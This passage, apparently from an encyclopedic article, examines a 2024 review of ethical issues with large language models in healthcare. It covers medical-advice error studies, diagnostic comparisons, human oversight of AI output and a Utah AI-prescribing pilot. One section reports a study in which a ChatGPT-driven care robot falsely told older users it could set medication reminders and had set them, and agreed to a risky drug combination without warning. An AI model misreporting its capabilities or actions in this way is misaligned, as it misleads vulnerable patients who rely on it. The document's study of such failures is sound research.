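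For the alkali burn, potentially harmful answers fell from five out of five with GPT-3.5 to one out of five with GPT-4o. For an eye scratched by a toddler, they rose from one to five. A newer model can thus correct one dangerous answer and introduce another, which an average over many cases would hide.

The Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases* describes a larger test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions. Researchers gave it 60 clinician-written scenarios covering 21 clinical areas. It underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies. In an asthma case, its explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting.

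The researchers expect real users to do no better, because people tend to leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice. This is plausible, but a chatbot can also do worse in a written test than it would with a real patient. Knebel and colleagues left GPT-4o's questions unanswered to keep the comparison fair, and they note that a patient who answered them might have received better advice.

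Knebel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,145 people in Germany in which 45% said they ask generative AI about symptoms or other health questions. Sixteen per cent said they had disregarded a doctor's advice in favour of the AI's.

### What one case report can show

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch state in their introduction that "case reports" have documented actual and potentially life-threatening damage from ChatGPT. They cite one, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024). The patient used ChatGPT to evaluate symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that is often a warning of a stroke. The patient relied on ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis and was treated only after a significant delay.

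Unlike tests on invented patients, the case connects a wrong answer to something a real person did. It shows that the sequence of events feared in the commentaries can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT about similar symptoms and went to hospital as a result. It also cannot show what this patient would have done without a chatbot, since people also delay after a web search, a talk with a relative or no advice at all. The phrase "caused by ChatGPT" in the title is therefore stronger than a single case can establish. A delay in treatment is also a lesser harm than the "actual damage" in the review.

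### Medical knowledge in English and other languages

*Assessing the performance of ChatGPT in answering questions regarding cirrhosis* (Yeo, Samaan and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 164 questions about cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and liver cancer, collected from medical institutions and patient groups on Facebook. The researchers asked the December 2022 version each question twice. Two liver transplant specialists graded the answers, and a third settled disagreements.

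The specialists rated 79.1% of the answers on cirrhosis and 74.0% of those on liver cancer as correct. Fewer than half of the answers on each topic were also comprehensive. No answer on cirrhosis was completely wrong, but some on cancer were. For example, ChatGPT suggested that diet might shrink a liver tumour, but there is no strong evidence for this.

Yeo and colleagues removed vague questions and corrected the wording of others, which made ChatGPT's task easier than it would be with real patients. The two specialists also disagreed on how to grade 19% of the cirrhosis questions and 25% of the cancer questions, so differences of a few percentage points between models are hard to interpret.

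Later results with chatbots from the same period look similar. *Large Language Models for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Chronic Liver Diseases*, a systematic review, describes a test in which free chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard correctly answered 70% to 85% of 150 common patient questions. They did worse on more technical questions, and their answers were often too hard for patients to read.

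A second paper by Yeo and colleagues covers questions in languages other than English. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch confuse the two papers in their tables, where they list GPT-4 and the multilingual questions under the English study, but they describe them correctly in the text. They cite the multilingual paper as a source for the hope that LLMs could reduce healthcare and racial disparities by overcoming language barriers.

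According to the study's title, GPT-4 outperformed the earlier ChatGPT on non-English questions about cirrhosis. But judging whether patients receive equal care requires comparing languages, not models, and the later evidence on that is less encouraging. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) found GPT-4o significantly more accurate and reliable in English than in Spanish on patients' questions about digestive diseases. Spanish speakers may still benefit from a chatbot if they would otherwise have no information, but English speakers benefit more, so the gap between them could widen.

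### Errors in summaries

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, tested language models on a task closer to the work of doctors and researchers. They took the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical treatments) in six fields, including heart failure and Alzheimer's disease. They removed the conclusions and had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT summarise the rest in four sentences. One specialist per field then compared the summaries with the abstracts.

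ChatGPT summarized abstracts best when it received only the objectives and main results. Under 10% of those summaries contained factual inconsistencies, and under 10% were potentially harmful. When it received the whole abstract, it made more mistakes and missed more important points, even though the abstracts averaged well under 1,000 words. Patient records can be far longer, so this result gives little reason to trust ChatGPT's summaries of them.

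Tang and colleagues sorted the errors by type. Some summaries contradicted the source, such as one that called certain antipsychotic drugs effective for psychosis in dementia when the Cochrane review had found a negligible effect. Others overstated or understated the certainty of the evidence. The team used the term "attribute errors" for mistakes in details, such as the wrong number of trials or a missing subtype of dementia. The specialists found no attribute error that could cause medical harm.

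Haltaufderheide and Ranisch report these as "attribution" errors, which suggests that ChatGPT credited claims to the wrong sources. Tang and colleagues describe a different problem, which was less dangerous in their sample. The review also omits the error rate when it says that ChatGPT tends to distort its sources. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's best summaries were factually consistent.

The specialists found no statements that ChatGPT had invented outright. This suggests that the risk of hallucination, the review's central worry, depends on the task and is lower when a model summarises a supplied text than when it answers without one. The specialists found fabricated statements in 28% of the human-written conclusions from the Cochrane reviews. That figure is probably too high, because they checked the conclusions only against the abstracts, and the full reviews may have supported some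 of those statements.

### Diagnosis and comparisons with doctors

In *Predicting dementia from spontaneous speech using large language models*, Agbavor and Liang (2022) transcribed recorded speech and used GPT-3, rather than a chatbot, to turn each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a separate program to tell the embeddings of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people.

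The program classified 80.3% of the people in the test set correctly. It detected 97.1% of those with Alzheimer's, but only 72.3% of the people it flagged had the disease. In a general practice, where far fewer people have Alzheimer's, a larger share of those flagged would be false alarms. Agbavor and Liang say the method needs validation on independent data.

Progress on this task has been moderate. *Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis* cites a later system by Bang and colleagues that added GPT-4's assessment of a speaker's fluency and reached 85.9%. The paper still calls for clinical validation.

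The records do not settle when an LLM would diagnose better than existing methods, but some compare models with professionals on narrower tasks. Rau and colleagues built a chatbot that uses the American College of Radiology's guidelines for choosing a scan, and according to the title of their preprint, it surpassed trained radiologists in following them. Padovan and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human experts in occupational medicine. Yeo and colleagues tested ChatGPT with published questionnaires on liver cancer screening. It answered only four of the eight questions in the first questionnaire correctly, but fewer than half of the physicians surveyed had answered each of those four correctly.

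Results on diagnosis have changed a great deal since then. In 2024, the German science news service idw reported that a Munich team had tested several LLMs, though not ChatGPT, on real patient data. Doctors made the right diagnosis in 89% of cases and the best model in 73%. One model recognised only 13% of gallbladder inflammations. The models' diagnoses could also change with the order of the information, or when the researchers asked for a "primary" instead of a "final" diagnosis.

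*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that instead favored AI over physicians. Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, and in 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%.

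The difference is probably smaller in ordinary practice than in the very hard cases, because a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The lead is also large in the emergency cases, which are the more relevant comparison.

These results are harder to reconcile with the poor advice that ChatGPT Health gave in emergencies. The difference is partly due to the task, since MAI-DxO could gather more information before making a diagnosis, while ChatGPT Health had to assess how urgently someone needed care. The asthma case shows that a system can identify the danger and still give the wrong advice.

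A chatbot's usefulness also depends on what the user tells it. esanum's *A chatbot that knows more than a doctor?* describes a study in which an AI outperformed doctors on six complex written cases, but doctors who had access to it used it poorly, and many did not enter the full case description. If trained doctors leave out information the model needs, patients are likely to leave out more, since they often do not know which symptoms matter. A high score on complete cases is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will help someone at home.

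### Which limits of 2023 still apply

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch wrote that most LLMs could not ask for clarification, which is no longer true in general. GPT-4o asked the user a question in all 50 of its conversations about eye complaints, and MAI-DxO questions the simulated patient as part of its method. But DeepSeek R1 never asked a question in the same test on eye complaints, so the ability still varies between products.

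Even at the time, how well a chatbot could access the internet and treatment guidelines depended on how its developer had set it up. Rau and colleagues had already given a chatbot the relevant guidelines, and Knebel and colleagues mentioned in April 2023 that the version of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Bing search engine cited its sources.

Some of the records include the claim that LLMs cannot replicate clinical reasoning. MAI-DxO's results refute this if it means that LLMs cannot use questions and tests to get from symptoms to a correct diagnosis. The claim may instead mean that LLMs do not reason as doctors do. Diagnostic scores cannot settle that question, but it has little bearing on whether patients will receive the right diagnosis.

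The models' sensitivity to wording has lasted longer. Esmaeilzadeh gave each case to the models with six styles of prompt and found fewer critical safety problems when the prompt included an instruction to consider risks first. The rate of such problems across all 90 responses was 12.2%. The breakdowns are less reliable, because the 23.1% rate for the hardest case does not correspond to a whole number of its 18 responses and must come from a different count.

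The "lack of real-world applications" that Haltaufderheide and Ranisch noted is also out of date. Knebel and colleagues cite reports that Chinese hospitals began using DeepSeek R1 shortly after its launch in 2025.

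## What the authors proposed and how later work has used the review

The texts that Haltaufderheide and Ranisch reviewed repeatedly call for ethical guidelines and human oversight, meaning that a person responsible for using an LLM checks, corrects or approves its output. The two authors agree with both demands but think they leave the difficult details unsettled. A rule requiring human oversight could mean that a doctor reads every answer before a patient sees it, or that a hospital looks at a few answers each month. The authors therefore want the debate to focus on what kind of oversight is acceptable for each use.

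### What counts as acceptable oversight

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch think the answer depends on the LLM's user and how much they know, the medical task, and how much harm a wrong or biased output could do. It also depends on how accurate and certain the output has to be, and on the alternative to the LLM.

For example, a researcher who asks for a summary of an article can check it against the original, and a mistake will usually waste only time. Someone at home with sudden chest pain cannot tell whether a chatbot's advice is right, and a mistake could be fatal. A warning to check the output might be enough for the researcher but would be almost useless to the person with chest pain.

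The proposal is more useful than a general call for oversight, but it is a research agenda rather than a standard a hospital could apply. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch give no thresholds or worked example. They favour "participatory strategies", which suggests that patients and clinicians should have a say, but they do not explain who would settle a disagreement, for example if a hospital manager accepted an error rate that patients would not.

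A pilot in the US state of Utah, approved more than two years after the review appeared, shows what such a decision can look like in practice. Utah is allowing an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review by physicians. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the system's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and from then on checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

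The move from the first stage to the second matters most, because a physician who reviews a prescription afterwards may find a mistake only once the patient has started treatment. That may be acceptable for an acne cream but would be much harder to defend for a blood thinner.

The number of patients in each stage matters too. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the first 100 patients was affected, and about an 8% chance that none of the first 500 was. Finding no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients is therefore weak evidence about rare ones. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's point is that whether such evidence is enough depends on how bad the mistakes could be.

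### Whether clinicians can do the checking

Staged review works only if the physician notices the mistakes. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. Roanne van Voorst, an anthropologist at the University of Amsterdam, writes about clinical algorithms in general. Her commentary draws on roundtable discussions with 121 doctors and nurses and 35 ethicists and software engineers, from a five-year project that includes fieldwork in hospitals in six countries.

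Van Voorst considers it naive to expect a clinician to judge an algorithm's advice independently. The algorithm influences the person supposed to check it. Some people trust computers too much, while others see so many false alarms that they ignore the real ones. Clinicians are also trained in medicine, not computing, and a few short courses will not close the gap. Software meant to explain an AI system's output does not reliably explain individual decisions.

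Another problem is that hospitals often expect AI to speed up work, which leaves staff less time to check its output. Van Voorst cites research on judges who were supposed to read each case file and compare their own conclusion with an AI's recommendation. Under time pressure, they often followed the recommendation without reading the file separately. An experienced doctor can compare an algorithm's output with her own impression of the patient, but Van Voorst worries that a doctor who has trained with AI from the start may have less to compare it with. Responsibility for errors could also shift from the people who design and buy the systems to the clinicians who use them.

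The commentary does not report how many participants raised each problem, and some of the evidence comes from courts and policing. It therefore gives good reasons to expect oversight to fail in some hospitals, but no estimate of how often. The argument about computing skills is weaker than the one about time, because a doctor can recognise a dangerous dose without knowing how the model arrived at it, but she needs time to check.

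Haltaufderheide and Ranisch published before van Voorst and do not discuss these objections, but their approach allows a reply. If acceptable oversight depends on the person doing it, a plan that relies on a clinician who lacks the time or ability to check the system's output is not acceptable. The hospital would have to give clinicians time to check, choose tasks that are easier to check, test the system more thoroughly beforehand, or not use the system. Checking a summary against a two-page letter takes minutes, for example, while checking a diagnosis may mean repeating most of the work.

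This reply goes beyond what they wrote, because their list of factors includes the user's expertise but not workload. Extra checking would also take some of the time that LLMs are supposed to save, and it would not solve the problem of declining skills. An arrangement that works today could stop working as clinicians lose practice, so a hospital would have to reassess it regularly.

Some later authors would give part of the task to institutions. In *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Xu (2026) argue that safe use cannot depend on individual vigilance. They want hospitals to record what a model wrote and what the clinician changed, audit the model's use periodically, and give patients a way to have a person review a disputed answer. They acknowledge that their analysis is conceptual and untested.

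According to EKFZ for Digital Health, a 2026 review in Nature by Clusmann and colleagues makes similar recommendations, including local teams that oversee AI and central units that detect incidents across institutions. EKFZ also reports that some clinicians already use LLMs informally, often without official safeguards. Hospitals would struggle to oversee this use if they didn't know about it.

### LLMs as a social experiment

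In their second proposal, Haltaufderheide and Ranisch first ask whether the current experimental use of LLMs is necessary and justified. They write that curiosity, more than rigorous method, seems to drive part of the research. In their view, some of it pushes the limits of what is ethically acceptable, particularly when researchers use sensitive data from real patients to explore what systems like ChatGPT can do.

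This criticism is sound in principle, because such a study puts patients' privacy at risk, and nobody learns enough from a poorly designed one to justify that risk. But the authors do not name the studies they mean, so readers cannot judge whether the criticism is fair. The criticism also does not apply to the many tests in the material they reviewed that used invented cases or general medical questions.

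They then suggest viewing the introduction of LLMs as a "social experiment", an idea from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its social benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn like a pair of glasses, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a known design is not. Laboratory tests and simulations can reduce the uncertainty, but some effects appear only once people use the technology, so introducing it is an experiment even if nobody calls it one.

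The idea responds to a dilemma that David Collingridge described. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know its effects. By the time they know, society may depend on it too heavily to change it easily. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, monitoring its effects and using what people learn to improve it. A project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, contrasts this approach with the assumption, shared by supporters and opponents of new technologies, that society decides just once whether to introduce them.

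Experiments on people usually require their informed consent, but van de Poel thinks this rule does not transfer well to technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone who will be affected. A patient could agree to the use of a chatbot on a hospital ward, for example, but nobody could ask everyone who might later read false health advice written by an LLM. If everyone affected had to agree, one person could also block something that benefits many others. And the information people need to make a sensible decision may not exist yet. He therefore derives sixteen conditions for acceptable experiments with technology from four broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. These conditions still have to be made more specific for each technology.

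Haltaufderheide and Ranisch adopt his account of uncertainty and his call for gradual introduction and learning at each step. They also agree that such experiments need ethical limits, but they do not go through the sixteen conditions or say which should apply to LLMs. They leave the conditions for "gradual experimentation and learning" to future research.

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch say they use the term "social experiment" descriptively, for a situation in which a technology's full effects become clear only after wide adoption. They conclude from this that LLMs have to be introduced step by step. The description alone does not support that conclusion, because someone could accept the description and decide to keep LLMs out of medicine altogether. The argument also needs a reason to use LLMs at all and a reason to limit harm while their effects are still unclear, and van de Poel's principles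 can supply both. They mention the duties of health professionals towards patients, but these do not obviously bind a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public.

The Utah pilot is close to the kind of deliberate experiment that van de Poel recommends. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla Health relief from certain state rules for twelve months under the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program. The state does not endorse the product, and the agreement generally leaves patients who suffer physical harm free to seek remedies under the laws that still apply. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Small pilots limit the damage if something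 goes wrong, but their size also makes them poor at revealing rare harms, so someone still has to watch for these after the system reaches more people.

Public chatbots were released without any such stages. In the 2026 University of Potsdam interview, Ranisch says that ChatGPT has probably spread faster than any previous technology. He compares the large-scale use of health chatbots to "a huge real-world experiment" with an unknown outcome. He considers chatbots good at assessing symptoms under ideal conditions but not yet reliable with real users. He adds that Google switched off its AI summaries for health searches after some of them contained wrong and even dangerous advice. Companies can correct a product after release, but people may already have acted on its advice.

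### False promises from a care robot

In *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024) tested Pepper, a humanoid robot, running a commercial app for the care of older people. The app sent users' spoken questions to ChatGPT and read out the answers. It could not remind users to take medication, and the authors wanted to know whether the robot would say that it could.

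Four testers spoke to the robot in German. They asked directly for a reminder in five different wordings, followed a script that began with a general question such as "Who are you?", or talked freely while playing a care home resident.

| Type of conversation | Completed | Robot claimed it could set a reminder | Robot claimed it had set one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 154 | 154 | 154 |
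| Script | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Free conversation | 36 | 31 | 28 |

Another 22 attempts ended early because of crashes or speech recognition problems. In 26 of the scripted conversations, the robot brought up medication reminders before the tester did. In 28 of the free conversations, it agreed to remind the user to take ibuprofen with torasemide, a drug that increases urine production, and did not warn that the two can interact dangerously.

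Ranisch and Haltaufderheide call this deception, meaning that the system gives users a false impression of what it can do, whether or not anyone intended it. The result is easier to interpret than most tests of medical advice because the function did not exist, which made every promise false. However, the study covers one app in one language and involved no patients, so it cannot show whether anyone missed a dose. The 154 identical results also come from only five wordings, so they are less varied than readers might assume from the total.

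The study shows that a single safety check may be of little use. In preliminary tests, ChatGPT refused to set a reminder when asked in English but falsely promised to do so in German. A few days later, the authors could no longer reproduce the false promise in the paid version. A developer who tested only in English, or only once, could have missed the problem. Human oversight at the bedside would not reliably catch it either, because a nurse may not be in the room when the robot makes the promise.

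It also illustrates the question of whether an experimental use is necessary. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide point out that ordinary rule-based software can easily handle medication reminders. For this task, the LLM added a risk without an obvious benefit.

### How later papers cite the review

An online citation aggregator listed 309 citations of the review in July 2026. Totals differ between indexes and do not show how citing papers used the review. Four citing papers illustrate different uses, but they are too few to show which is most common.

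Two later works cite the review as background. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide list it among works on the ethics of LLMs. In *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, Fareed and colleagues describe it as one of several earlier surveys.

Although Yarar and colleagues rate the 2024 review's method "critically low", they cite it in their umbrella review for the risks of racial bias against Black people, damage to the relationship between doctor and patient, loss of skills and growing inequality. Two of these claims can look better supported than they are because Yarar and colleagues leave out important detail. The evidence of racial bias comes from an experiment with a single scenario about painkillers, but they say only that a systematic review mentioned such bias. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch reported a concern about researchers losing skills, but Yarar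 and colleagues cite them on the deskilling of the workforce in general.

Only one of the four papers uses the argument about oversight. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer*, cite the review when they recommend that ethical frameworks reflect the needs of different medical situations and the thresholds patients find acceptable. They suggest starting with low-risk uses, such as coding patient records, screening, and extracting information from medical notes.

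The recommendation needs more detail. Screening, for example, is low-risk only if someone is likely to notice when the model misses a patient. Zhong and colleagues also found that 26 of their 28 studies reported human involvement, but this included help with designing or evaluating a system, so the figure does not show that anyone checked the output during patient care.

None of the four papers discusses the argument about social experiments. Yang and Xu's call for continuous oversight that differs between clinicians and patients is close to both proposals, but they cite Fareed and colleagues instead of Haltaufderheide and Ranisch. Their article is therefore evidence that others have reached similar conclusions, but not that the review influenced them.

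### Comparison with the review by Fareed and colleagues

Fareed and colleagues criticise the 2024 review for relying on data from 2023 and on preprints, which they say limits its geographic diversity and how far its findings apply elsewhere. The age of the material is a limitation, but including preprints would not by itself narrow the range of countries it covers.

The two reviews selected and counted their material differently:

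| | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Search | July 2023 | June 2025 |
| Texts included | 53 | 27 |
| Preprints, letters and editorials | Included | Excluded |
| Access | No restriction reported | Open access only |
| How it counts concerns | Coded statements, with several concerns possible per text | One main concern per paper |
| Main concerns | Fairness, bias, avoiding harm, transparency, privacy and hallucination | Bias and fairness (7 papers); safety and reliability (4); transparency (4); accountability and law (4); privacy (3) |

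Both reviews emphasize bias, transparency and privacy. This agreement is not just a result of the reviews including the same papers, because most of the 53 records could not have met the later review's criteria in the form that Haltaufderheide and Ranisch read.

The order of the concerns is less informative. Of the 27 papers in the later review, 16 came from the ACM Digital Library, which specialises in computing. Bias may top the list partly because computing researchers can measure it by changing a patient's details and comparing the outputs. False information is the central worry in the 2024 review, but it looks less important in the later one because Fareed and colleagues divide it between safety and a small misinformation category.

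### Press coverage

The news site DailyAI covered the review in July 2024 and wrote that AI "is already being employed" in areas such as medical imaging, drug development and triage. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch had found mostly proposals and tests, and noted a "lack of real-world applications, especially in the clinic".

Haltaufderheide and Ranisch's wording may have contributed to the mistake. In the abstract they refer to the "current deployment" of LLMs, and in the discussion they describe ChatGPT as "widely adopted" in healthcare. These statements are compatible if many professionals were trying ChatGPT on their own initiative while few hospitals had made it part of patient care, but the authors do not explain the difference.

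Haltaufderheide and Ranisch support ethical guidance, but they mainly recommend oversight that varies with the user, the task and the possible harm. DailyAI also reports that they call for "universal ethical guidelines", which is nearly the opposite of their main recommendation.
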